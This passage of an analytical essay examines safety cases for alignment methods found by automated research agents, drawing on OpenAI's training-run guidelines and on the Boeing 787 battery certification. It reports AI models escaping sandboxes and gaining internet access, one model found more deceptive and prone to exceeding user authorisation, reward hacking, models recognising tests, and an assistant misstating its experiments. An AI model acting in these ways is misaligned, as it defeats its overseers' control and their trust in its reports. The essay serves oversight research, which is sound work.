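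This score rewards agreement with the original research, whether or not that research was right. If all ten studies rest on a false assumption, a condensed study that rests on the same assumption will predict their results perfectly, and the risk will still be 9%. The condensed study helps only because people could read it closely enough to question its assumptions, which they might never do for a thousand studies. An agent that optimises the score has no reason to make the assumption easy to see, so the company should require it to list its assumptions separately.

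### Deliberately different evidence

The most direct remedy is to use studies that would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose, for example, that five of the ten studies use behavioural tests and five use readings of the model's internal activity, and that each group relies on a different assumption. If each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being false, ten favourable results reduce the risk to about 1.1%, compared with 9.1% for ten equally accurate studies that all share one assumption.

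The two assumptions may be related, however. A model that recognises tests might behave well during them and also produce misleading internal activity. If one assumption is false in half the cases where the other is false, the risk is 4.8%. A developer who claims that two kinds of evidence are independent must therefore also justify that claim.

Agents are unlikely to provide this variety unless asked. Chen and colleagues ran two extra agents that could use a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. These agents' best methods were more novel and did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the separate Petri audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Asking for novelty changes what agents try, but a new method can still rely on an old assumption. A better request would specify which assumption the next study must avoid.

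A developer can also test the assumption. In the ten-study example, researchers could run one of the studies on a model they deliberately trained to scheme. The study should come out unfavourable 70% of the time if the assumption is true, but only 10% of the time if it is false. An unfavourable result would reduce the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to about 1.6%, and the estimated risk for the real model from 9% to about 1.5%. That is a larger reduction than any number of further studies of the real model could provide, as long as the trained schemer resembles one that might arise by accident.

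Combining the results needs its own test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a red team have agents hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team, with help from AI, tries to find them. If the red team planted false assumptions shared by several papers, the exercise would measure how often reviewers miss them. A developer could then replace the guessed 10% with an estimate based on evidence, at least for the kinds of error the red team had thought of.

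## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, so that part of a model's assessment happens before it finishes training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The proposal followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

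A new alignment method could reach a frontier model through such a run, so the guidelines are probably the closest thing in company practice to a rule for using what an automated research loop produces.

### The evidence a team has to collect

Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three technical parts of a case.

- For alignment training, the team has to reduce the risk that training teaches bad behaviour. Agents and people review the training data, and agents repair tasks that a model could win by reward hacking. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
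- For containment, the team has to secure both the sandbox and the research infrastructure around it, and keep attacking them to find gaps. It stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- For monitoring, the team needs a system that catches nearly all misbehaviour of known types. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The Indian Express adds that developers should set a level of test recognition that blocks a run, and that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the monitors that read it less useful. The newspaper also says the red team should attack the sandbox with saved copies of the frontier model.

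A monitor that catches nearly everything usually also raises many false alarms. Suppose agents produce a million records, ten of which contain real misbehaviour, and the monitor flags one harmless record in a thousand. Staff would get about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive an alert about a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and should otherwise pause the activity. At half an hour each, 1,000 alerts would take 500 hours. OpenAI has automated investigators look at possible problems first, which saves work but means that the use of another AI system has to be justified in the safety case.

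The team can also measure the monitor only on known misbehaviour. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that a long-running model had failed during limited internal use in ways that none of its pre-deployment tests covered. The company paused access, wrote new tests and improved its monitoring before letting staff use the model again. A safety case based on the earlier tests would have missed these failures even though the test results were accurate.

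### A dissent report and three vetoes

After the training team writes its case, someone from another team writes a "dissent report" that describes any holes in the argument, which safety engineers call defeaters, and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to the report, and then the case goes to senior leaders.

As Bu describes it, the reviewers include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is responsible for the case and for the response to any incident, and safety counts in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it. If someone finds a new problem, such as a security hole, that might invalidate the case, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected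 run.

Individual vetoes help when one of the three leaders notices something the others have missed, but much less when all three rely on the same document and face the same pressure to finish the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power isn't confined to one level of management.

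He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. If containment stops 99% of attempts, one successful escape suggests about a hundred attempts, each of which was evidence about alignment. A company that recorded only the escape would miss nearly all of this evidence about its model, although it would still have good information about its sandbox.

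### The concession about aviation and nuclear power

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. This explanation is reasonable, since the assumptions behind one model's safety case may not hold for a more capable model, whereas aircraft engineers can usually rely on a metal to behave the same way from year to year.

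But part of the shortfall is unrelated to emergent behaviour. The guidelines mostly set out procedures, such as reviewing data and red-teaming sandboxes, whereas Buhl, Sett and colleagues call for outcomes. Neither Bu nor Mowshowitz reports that the guidelines set a maximum acceptable probability of harm, like the American limit on the probability of core damage in a reactor. OpenAI could set such a limit now, even if its estimates would be rough.

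Mowshowitz thinks that fully implementing the guidelines would be "miles ahead" of current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that the guidelines list risks and address them one by one, which misses any risk that nobody thought of.

### From research to release

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced, and set out three stages for a model. The company trains and tests the model in sandboxes during the research stage, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally releases it to people outside the company. The model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

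OpenAI's main safety argument changes between research and internal use. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is a control argument. Once employees give the model access to more of the internet and the company's code, safety depends more on alignment, and the argument moves towards trustworthiness. A flawed alignment method might therefore do little damage during research, and the most important time to find the flaw is the review before internal use.

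The control argument has failed once since the July incident. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that finds website addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

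The 35-second switch works only after somebody gives the instruction. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to investigate. If those limits still apply, a model could keep working for an hour before anyone used the switch. A safety case should therefore estimate what an agent could do in that full hour.

### What outsiders have seen

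OpenAI does not appear to have published a full safety case for any training run, nor does anyone outside the company appear to have published a review of one. The closest thing so far is a set of assessments that four organisations agreed to carry out inside the company, which OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each firm will do. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, Goodfire will study models during training, and Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers. The firms had not yet reported at the time of the announcement.

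In a later post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These could be the top-level claims of a real safety case, because each might be false and someone can test it. The second and third depend heavily on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use would mean little if a model could plan subversion without leaving any trace.

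Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for the reports' conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as employees.

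When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it also asked external assessors to review how it had estimated the worst harm someone could do by retraining them. The assessors examined the methods and results instead of repeating the expensive training. A company could have an alignment method reviewed the same way if finding the method took a lot of computing power.

### A method that an agent produced last week

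Suppose an automated research loop produces a training method that reduces deception, and OpenAI wants to use it in its next model. Under OpenAI's rules, four events could lead to a new review or stricter controls, and none of them depends on who or what invented the method. A frontier reinforcement learning run might start or resume, someone might find a problem with the existing safety case, the model might move to the next stage, or it might reach a higher level of capability.

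Some methods produced by automated research could fall outside the safety case requirement altogether. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a limit that OpenAI pointed out, according to The Indian Express. In Anthropic's August experiment, nearly all the agents' methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own better answers, which does not have to involve reinforcement learning. Read literally, the guidelines would let a company apply such a method after the training run had ended, with no review required until the model moved to internal use.

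A capability threshold might also miss a new alignment method. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI would base these limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A new alignment method might change how a model treats its users while barely affecting its perplexity.

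If a review took place, the company could reuse most of the old safety case's evidence for containment, unless the method gave the model new tools or made it more capable. It would need new evidence for alignment training, because the data, the grader or both would be new.

An alignment method's effect on monitoring is easier to overlook. OpenAI's monitors include classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). A method that changes this activity could make the classifiers less accurate, even if it made the model more honest. The developer could check for this by having the newly trained model process old records of known misbehaviour and counting how many the classifiers still catch.

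Apollo's third claim would again start with no evidence, because nobody would have used the newly trained model yet. Smaller trial runs could supply some evidence for the other claims. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it studied the model's behaviour and tested its safeguards in smaller runs. That is sensible, but results from smaller runs may not hold at larger scale. In Anthropic's April experiment, a method that worked on small models gave no clear improvement on Sonnet 4.

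The method's origin should also matter, even though it triggers nothing. A good result is weaker evidence when it is the best of 150 attempts, and the agents that check the training data may share blind spots with the agent that invented the method. Whoever writes the dissent report should therefore be able to see the record of the search, including failed attempts.

OpenAI has warned that people may struggle to monitor or direct AI development as AI does more of the research, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The amount of reviewing alone could become a problem. Ten loops that each finished a method every 48 hours would produce 35 methods a week. If a dissent report on one method took one person a week, OpenAI would need 35 people just to write the reports. It would do better to choose the few methods it wants, freeze them before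 the run and review them together, which would also show whether one method undoes the effect of another.

### Other companies and the law

Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic assesses the risk from its models in a Risk Report every three to six months, so one report can cover many methods. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company prepares a response plan when a model reaches a capability threshold, and internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan. OpenAI's guidelines apply earlier than either, at the start of a run, which suits a new training method better.

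The AI industry has been slow to adopt outside checks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three included conditions for halting development but stated only an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Listing those conditions would be very useful for automated research. One could be that a new training method has been applied since the last safety tests. But the framework covers released models and only some internal ones, so it leaves out much of what happens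 during training.

Companies that sign the EU code send the EU's AI Office a model report when they release a model. They must update the report if something materially undermines their justification, which can include further training that changes how the model behaves. For their most capable models, they must usually send an update at least every six months. In Illinois, SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. California passed audit laws in 2026.

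The table compares these intervals with the search times in the two Anthropic experiments, which were about five days in April and up to 48 hours per fault in August.

| Interval | Five-day searches one loop could finish | 48-hour searches one loop could finish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's assessment (four months) | 24 | 60 |
| EU model report (six months) | 36 | 91 |
| Illinois audit (one year) | 73 | 182 |

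The mismatch is less serious than it looks, because a method does no harm to a frontier model until the company uses it. The EU code's rule about material changes is therefore more important here than its six-month limit. But the rule lets the company decide whether a change is material, and a developer who believes a method only makes the model safer may be slow to report it as a risk.

An annual audit could be useful if it examined how the company adopts new methods. Suppose the company adopted 40 methods in a year and skipped the required fresh test for four of them. An auditor who picked ten at random would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. The audit would come too late to prevent the first skipped test, but it would give the company a reason not to skip tests repeatedly.

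### When a company writes its own case

The company that writes the safety case usually also wants the run to go ahead. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that months before the July incident, two employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. A formal dissent report would at least have put the warning in front of people with a veto, but it would not have changed the release date the company was working towards.

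David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and blamed the culture more than a lack of rules. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants AI companies to have backup systems that catch human mistakes, as nuclear plants and busy airports do. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

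Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes its reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. He thinks a lab should first guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems. That requirement is close to the traditional burden of proof in a safety case.

Dissent also depends on employees feeling able to criticise a run. In October, OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on some of the early safety-case papers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports their warning that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI says that they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.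 Even if that is true, anyone writing a dissent report needs to be confident beforehand that they won't be dismissed for it, so explicit protection for them would be an easy addition to the guidelines.

The company's best answer is that it has accepted delays. Besides pausing training, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. The cancellation is good evidence that bad test results can stop a release, but weaker evidence that a safety case would stop a profitable model, because Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users.

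OpenAI also argues that common standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind competitors, and could define what counts as high-quality evidence. InfoCom notes that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI has published perplexity figures to help establish a shared measure, but they come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

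## The Boeing 787 battery: approving a design the rules did not cover

A company that wants to use a new alignment method has no accepted standard to judge it by. American aviation law has a procedure for a similar problem. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *14 C.F.R. § 21.16 Special conditions* applies when the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) safety standards do not suit an aircraft because of a "novel or unusual design feature". It requires the FAA to write special conditions for that aircraft that provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. Under *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations* of the same code, the manufacturer must show that the aircraft meets both the ordinary rules and any special conditions.

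The FAA used this procedure for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. Two of them failed within nine days in January 2013, about 16 months after Boeing delivered the first aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, explained in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) how the FAA had approved the design.

### The conditions of 2007

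Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries. The FAA's battery rules dated from 1965, and it had added to them in the late 1970s after fires and failures of nickel-cadmium batteries increased. Airlines had little experience with lithium-ion batteries, but makers of phones and electric cars had reported problems with overcharging, over-discharging and flammable ingredients.

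The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) contained nine requirements, similar to those it had set for the Airbus A380. Two are especially relevant to what happened later:

- The design must prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".
- The installation must prevent hazardous effects on the aircraft's structure or essential systems from the most heat that a short circuit in the battery, or in one of its cells, can produce.

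A pilots' union asked the FAA to require a way for the crew to put out a battery fire in flight. The FAA replied that its rules and conditions were meant to prevent such fires, and it did not add the requirement.

### How Boeing argued that the battery was safe

Boeing hired the French company Thales to design part of the electrical system, and Thales hired the Japanese company GS Yuasa to make the batteries. Each aircraft has two, both with eight cells. One is the main battery, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit (APU) in the tail.

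Boeing classified the battery venting smoke and fire as a catastrophic event, which meant it had to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Venting smoke without fire was classified as hazardous, with a limit of once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing concluded that overcharging was the only known way to start a fire, and added protections against it. It assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make that cell vent smoke, but that the failure would not spread to other cells.

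This assumption determined which limit applied to short circuits. Boeing predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. If one venting in 100 had led to a fire, those fires alone would have reached the limit of one in a billion flight hours.

The predicted rate came from about 14,000 similar GS Yuasa cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. That record may well have been long enough to support the prediction. Showing with 95% confidence that an eight-cell battery vents less than once in 10 million hours would take about two years of continuous service from each of the 14,000 cells without a failure. The NTSB found the statistical method consistent with industry practice. But it found no documented analysis of whether the cells would face the same conditions on an aircraft, where altitude changes, for example, put extra stress on them.

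The evidence that a short circuit would not spread was weaker. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a charged battery. The cell gave off smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. At 95% confidence, one favourable test rules out only failure rates above 95%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 favourable tests in a row.

The test was also milder than real service. GS Yuasa tested a preproduction battery at the temperature of a typical flight and did not ground its metal case, which would be grounded on the aircraft.

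### January 2013

On 7 January, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic saw two small flames at the APU battery. The passengers had already left, but one firefighter suffered minor injuries. On 16 January, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed during a flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the US 787 fleet that day.

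The 787s in service had flown less than 52,000 hours in total. At Boeing's predicted rate, the chance of two or more failures in that time was about 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was at least 385 times the prediction. Two failures are too few for a precise estimate, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval is about 47 times the prediction.

In Boston, a short circuit in one cell caused thermal runaway, an uncontrollable rise in temperature and pressure, which spread to the other seven. Investigators never found out what had caused the short circuit. They did repeat the nail test under different conditions:

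| Who ran the test | Temperature | Case grounded | Runaway spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | 10–15°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | 70°C | Yes | Yes |
| NTSB and Underwriters Laboratories | 70°C | No | Yes |

Either a hot battery or realistic electrical connections seem to have been enough for the runaway to spread. GS Yuasa's test had neither.

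The 70°C in the table was the battery's maximum operating temperature. Boeing had chosen the limit used for nickel-cadmium batteries on other aircraft, but the NTSB's tests showed that these lithium-ion cells begin to heat themselves at about 62°C.

### Why the reviews missed it

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that runaway would not spread, but did not state this assumption or give engineering reasons for it. The FAA engineers and the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA who reviewed the assessment did not notice the problem. The minutes of the monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA contain no discussion of it.

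The FAA's conditions clearly covered thermal runaway, but Boeing's battery specification did not define what should happen if one cell went into runaway, so nobody planned a certification test for that case. The NTSB thinks the gap would probably have been obvious if the paperwork had linked each condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions, design requirements and tests.

Other results gave false reassurance. In 2009 a cell vented during a test of the electrical system, and the runaway did not spread. The batteries also passed several abuse tests. A Boeing representative later cited these results alongside the nail test, but the 2009 test was not designed to check whether a runaway would spread, and none of the abuse tests drove a cell into runaway. The extra results therefore added little evidence, just as ten favourable studies add little when they share an untested assumption.

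In November 2006, the month of the nail test, a development battery caught fire at a supplier's building. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. Boeing's suppliers redesigned the battery to interrupt abnormal charging, which improved protection against the cause of fire that Boeing had already considered.

Boeing had said it was using draft FAA guidance that recommended extra caution when a critical assumption could not be fully justified, but it did not take that approach until the 2013 redesign. Boeing then put more insulation between the cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box with a duct to the outside. The enclosure protects the aircraft even if runaway spreads, so Boeing did not need to know what had caused the short circuit.

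### What carries over to a new alignment method

The FAA was right to write its conditions before it saw Boeing's safety assessment. It identified the hazard two years before Boeing completed the assessment and more than five years before the Boston fire. A company could likewise write conditions for an alignment method before its agents start searching for one. For example, it could require that any improvement persist through later training. Writing the conditions first would make it harder to adjust them to suit whatever the agents found.

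Boeing's safety assessment relied on a nail test done ten months before the FAA issued its final conditions. As well as setting conditions, the company developing the model should therefore decide in advance which new test will check each one, and under what circumstances. If it plans to give the model six weeks of further training, a test done before that training does not show whether the resulting model meets the condition.

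The case also shows how a good record in one setting can obscure a weak assumption about another. The cells' record in industrial use could be accurate and still provide little evidence about how they would perform in an aircraft. The same is true of the small-model results in Anthropic's April experiment, where a method that worked on those models did not clearly improve Sonnet 4.

An untested assumption is most dangerous when people use it to justify removing other protections. Boeing believed that a short circuit could not cause a spreading fire, so it did not design for one. A company that relaxed its monitoring because a new method had apparently removed deception would be making a similar mistake. It would do better to keep the monitoring until it had tested the method under real operating conditions.

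### What does not carry over

Thermal runaway is a known physical hazard that engineers can cause by driving a nail into a battery cell and measure with a thermometer. The closest equivalent for scheming is to deliberately train a model to scheme, but that model may not resemble one that learned to scheme by accident. The nail test has a similar weakness, since a nail is an imperfect substitute for a natural short circuit, and the NTSB recommended research into better substitutes. But a model might also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which a battery cannot do.

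Aircraft design is also much slower than automated research. Nearly seven years passed between Boeing's meeting with the FAA in 2004 and the aircraft's approval in August 2011. Writing the conditions took the first three years, which is far too long to repeat for every method an automated research loop produces. But the FAA's conditions concern a design feature, so they would also apply to later versions of the 787 that share it. A company could similarly write one set of conditions for all methods that train a model on its own answers, and another for methods that alter its internal activity.

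The largest difference is that aviation has an independent regulator. The FAA can refuse to approve an aircraft or ground it after an accident. Under the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, a manufacturer generally has 24 hours to report a fire after determining that faulty equipment caused it. AI companies mostly write their own conditions and decide whether they have met them.

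Even so, the FAA depended heavily on Boeing, whose employees made some of the official findings. The FAA did not audit GS Yuasa before the fires because it regarded the battery as a redundant system. In March 2014, a joint team from the FAA and Boeing concluded that the 787 "was soundly designed". Eight months later, the NTSB blamed the incident on Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA's failure to notice. So an AI regulator would also need a separate body to investigate its mistakes.

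### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In their view, researchers working on frontier AI mostly try to justify a system after developers have built it, and count it as safe because the developer "cannot find issues with the system upon deployment". They point out that Clymer and colleagues' framework focuses on deployment decisions, and that other researchers propose separate cases for stages such as pre-training, although decisions at one stage affect the next.

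Safety engineers begin by listing hazards, which they track in a log. They remove the ones they can, make the others less likely or less severe, and record the risk that remains. Someone responsible for the system then decides whether to accept that risk.

A model may learn about chemical weapons from its training data. Feakins and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot remove all of that information could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add safeguards for the requests that still get through, and document the remaining risk. They also suggest that managers consider the dangers of a new architecture before anyone builds it, particularly if its reasoning would be harder to read.

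They warn that a case written only at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. Their criticism also weakens the usual argument for adopting safety cases, that other industries have used them successfully, because that success is poor evidence for a version that leaves out most of what those industries do.

The criticism applies to automated research. If agents spend two days raising a score and people then look for reasons to trust the winning method, the safety case cannot influence the search. A hazard log could, because each time the agents found a new way to cheat, the team would record it, change the research environment and check whether earlier methods had used the same trick.

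### The reply that alignment has no settled hazards

An alignment researcher could answer that this practice depends on knowledge the field lacks. Boeing's engineers could list a battery's parts, the ways each could fail and the effects on the aircraft, but nobody can list the parts of a language model that might fail and cause scheming, or say how often they would. Tests of a finished model may then be the best evidence available, because researchers do not know which earlier decisions would have prevented scheming.

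Feakins and colleagues concede much of this. They leave open what counts as a hazard, and they say that many quantitative methods may not work well for such uncertain systems. The usual calculation of risk from probability and severity fails if the harm is human extinction, because even a negligible probability seems to make the risk infinite. They suggest the British principle of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop when the effort and expense of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But applying that principle still requires estimating how much each precaution reduces the risk.

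The reply is convincing about failure rates, because a figure such as one in 10 million for scheming would rest on even less evidence than Boeing's did. It is less convincing as a reason to leave the safety case until the end. The FAA also lacked an established understanding of how lithium-ion batteries would behave on airliners, but it still wrote useful conditions based on problems reported in other industries. AI developers have their own records of models reward hacking, recognizing tests and escaping sandboxes to draw on.

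The 787 also shows the limits of traditional methods. Boeing classified hazards, analysed failures and changed the battery twice during development, yet its prediction was still wrong by a factor of hundreds. The most useful practice for alignment to borrow first may be listing the assumptions behind a method and planning what to do if each one is false. Developers can start that list before they train anything and without estimating any failure rates.

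## A worked case for a newly produced method

A developer can list assumptions and plan for their failure even when nobody understands the method. Suppose a company's automated research loop has produced a training method that makes a research assistant deceive its users less often, and nobody has a theory of why it works. The company, the assistant and their results are invented, but any number from a real experiment is given with its source.

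The assistant is a language model that runs machine-learning experiments for the company's staff and writes about 2,000 reports a month. It sometimes describes an experiment it never ran, or gives a better score than the one in the log. The loop tried 160 training methods on a small model from the same family, and the company wants to apply the best one to the assistant.

### The top claim

Nobody could test a claim that the method "prevents deception", because it has no limits. The company claims something narrower:

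- **Model:** this version of the assistant, with the new method as its last training step.
- **Use:** machine-learning experiments that staff request and the assistant runs in a sandbox.
- **Error rate:** fewer than 1 in 200 reports misstate the assistant's own work in a way that contradicts a record it has read.
- **Expiry:** after 90 days, or as soon as someone changes the assistant's weights, tools or users.

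The sandbox keeps logs that the assistant cannot edit, so a program can compare each report with what happened. An honest misreading of a log also counts as a misstatement, so the rate slightly overestimates deception. The claim does not cover lies about anything else, such as the assistant's reasons for choosing an experiment.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose that anyone writing a safety case should search for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, and record them in the case. The author can show that a defeater is mistaken, or remove it by changing the system or the case. Some doubts always remain, and the author has to examine each one and consciously accept it. The case is good enough when none of the remaining credible doubts would change the conclusion.

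*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds of defeater, which would look like this for the research assistant:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, last week's logs contradict 30 reports.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the program that compares reports with logs misses half of the misstatements.
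- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning. For example, the tests used only short tasks, so even a perfect result does not show that the assistant is honest in long projects.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step to be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. This often requires an extra condition, for example that a list of hazards is complete. An author who cannot yet support the condition can add a placeholder labelled "something missing here", which keeps the gap visible.

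Few people use this approach so far. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named the approach as a way to gain confidence in a case. It still suits a method without a theory, because the company mainly has to manage the gaps.

### Sub-claim 1: the result is not an artefact of the loop

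Two engineers who did not work on the loop retrain the small model from the winning code on a clean machine and get the same improvement. The company also plants 50 known cheats among the loop's submissions, and its cheating monitor catches 46 of them. If there was a 10% chance that the winning method contained a cheat of this kind, a clean result from the monitor reduces that to about 1%.

The strongest defeater is a cheat unlike any of the planted ones, such as training data that imitates the benchmark in a new way. Retraining would not reveal it, because the data is part of the method and would produce the same improvement again.

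People can look for such a cheat in one method, but not in 160. The agents' deception method that Chen and colleagues published in full uses roughly 2,000 to 2,600 training examples. At 30 seconds each, one person could read 2,600 examples in about 22 hours.

If the reader finds imitations of the benchmark, the company should remove them and retrain. If the improvement then disappears, the company should reject the method and recheck every other method from the same run, because the monitor has missed something.

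### Sub-claim 2: the tests measure deception

In Chen and colleagues' deception run, all three scores that the agents optimised came from one benchmark, MASK. On MASK, a model is scored as lying if under pressure it contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. The agents' published method plants false statements about capitals, chemical symbols, currencies, languages and continents. Good results there are weak evidence that a model will report honestly on its own experiments.

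The company therefore has people write 2,000 new tasks. In each task, the assistant runs an experiment, which may fail, and then answers fixed questions about what it ran and what scores it got. Before training with the new method, 60 of the assistant's 2,000 reports contained a misstatement, and after training 4 did.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much more likely a result is if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure they describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

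weight = (P(result if true) − P(result if false)) ÷ (P(result if true) + P(result if false))

Suppose the company thinks it would see a good MASK score 95% of the time if the method makes reports honest, and 70% of the time if it does not. The weight is 0.25 ÷ 1.65, or about 0.15, on a scale where 1 is the maximum and 0 means the result doesn't help. If the figures for the company's own test are 90% and 10%, its weight is 0.8. These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer ratings such as low, medium and high. But even a rough comparison shows that more benchmark results like the first would not add much.

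The strongest defeater is that the assistant has become vague instead of honest. A report that "most runs succeeded" is consistent with many different results. One of the human researchers in Chen and colleagues' study warned of a similar problem on MASK, where a model that stopped expressing beliefs would look safer but be less honest.

The company deals with this by counting every evasive answer as a misstatement. In the example, the count stays at 4. If it had risen to 30, the error rate would have been 1.5% and the top claim would have been false.

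### Sub-claim 3: the gain survives correction for selection

Part of the benchmark score of the best of 160 methods is probably due to luck, so the company does not use that score in the case. It chose the method and froze the code before anyone wrote the 2,000 tasks, and it ran the test once. The test found four misstatements in 2,000 reports, a rate of 0.2%. At 95% confidence, the true rate is at most 0.46%, just below the limit of 0.5%.

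This calculation would be wrong if somebody had tested several finalists and reported only the best. A model with a true error rate of exactly 0.5% has about a 3% chance of making four or fewer misstatements in one test. If the company tested five such models, there would be a 14% chance that at least one did that well.

The test server's records can show how many finalists there were. If there were five, the company should require 99% confidence for each one, to keep the overall chance of a mistake at about 5%. The upper limit then rises to 0.58%, and the top claim fails. The company could weaken the claim to 1 in 170 reports or test its chosen model again on new tasks.

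### Sub-claim 4: it transfers to the target model

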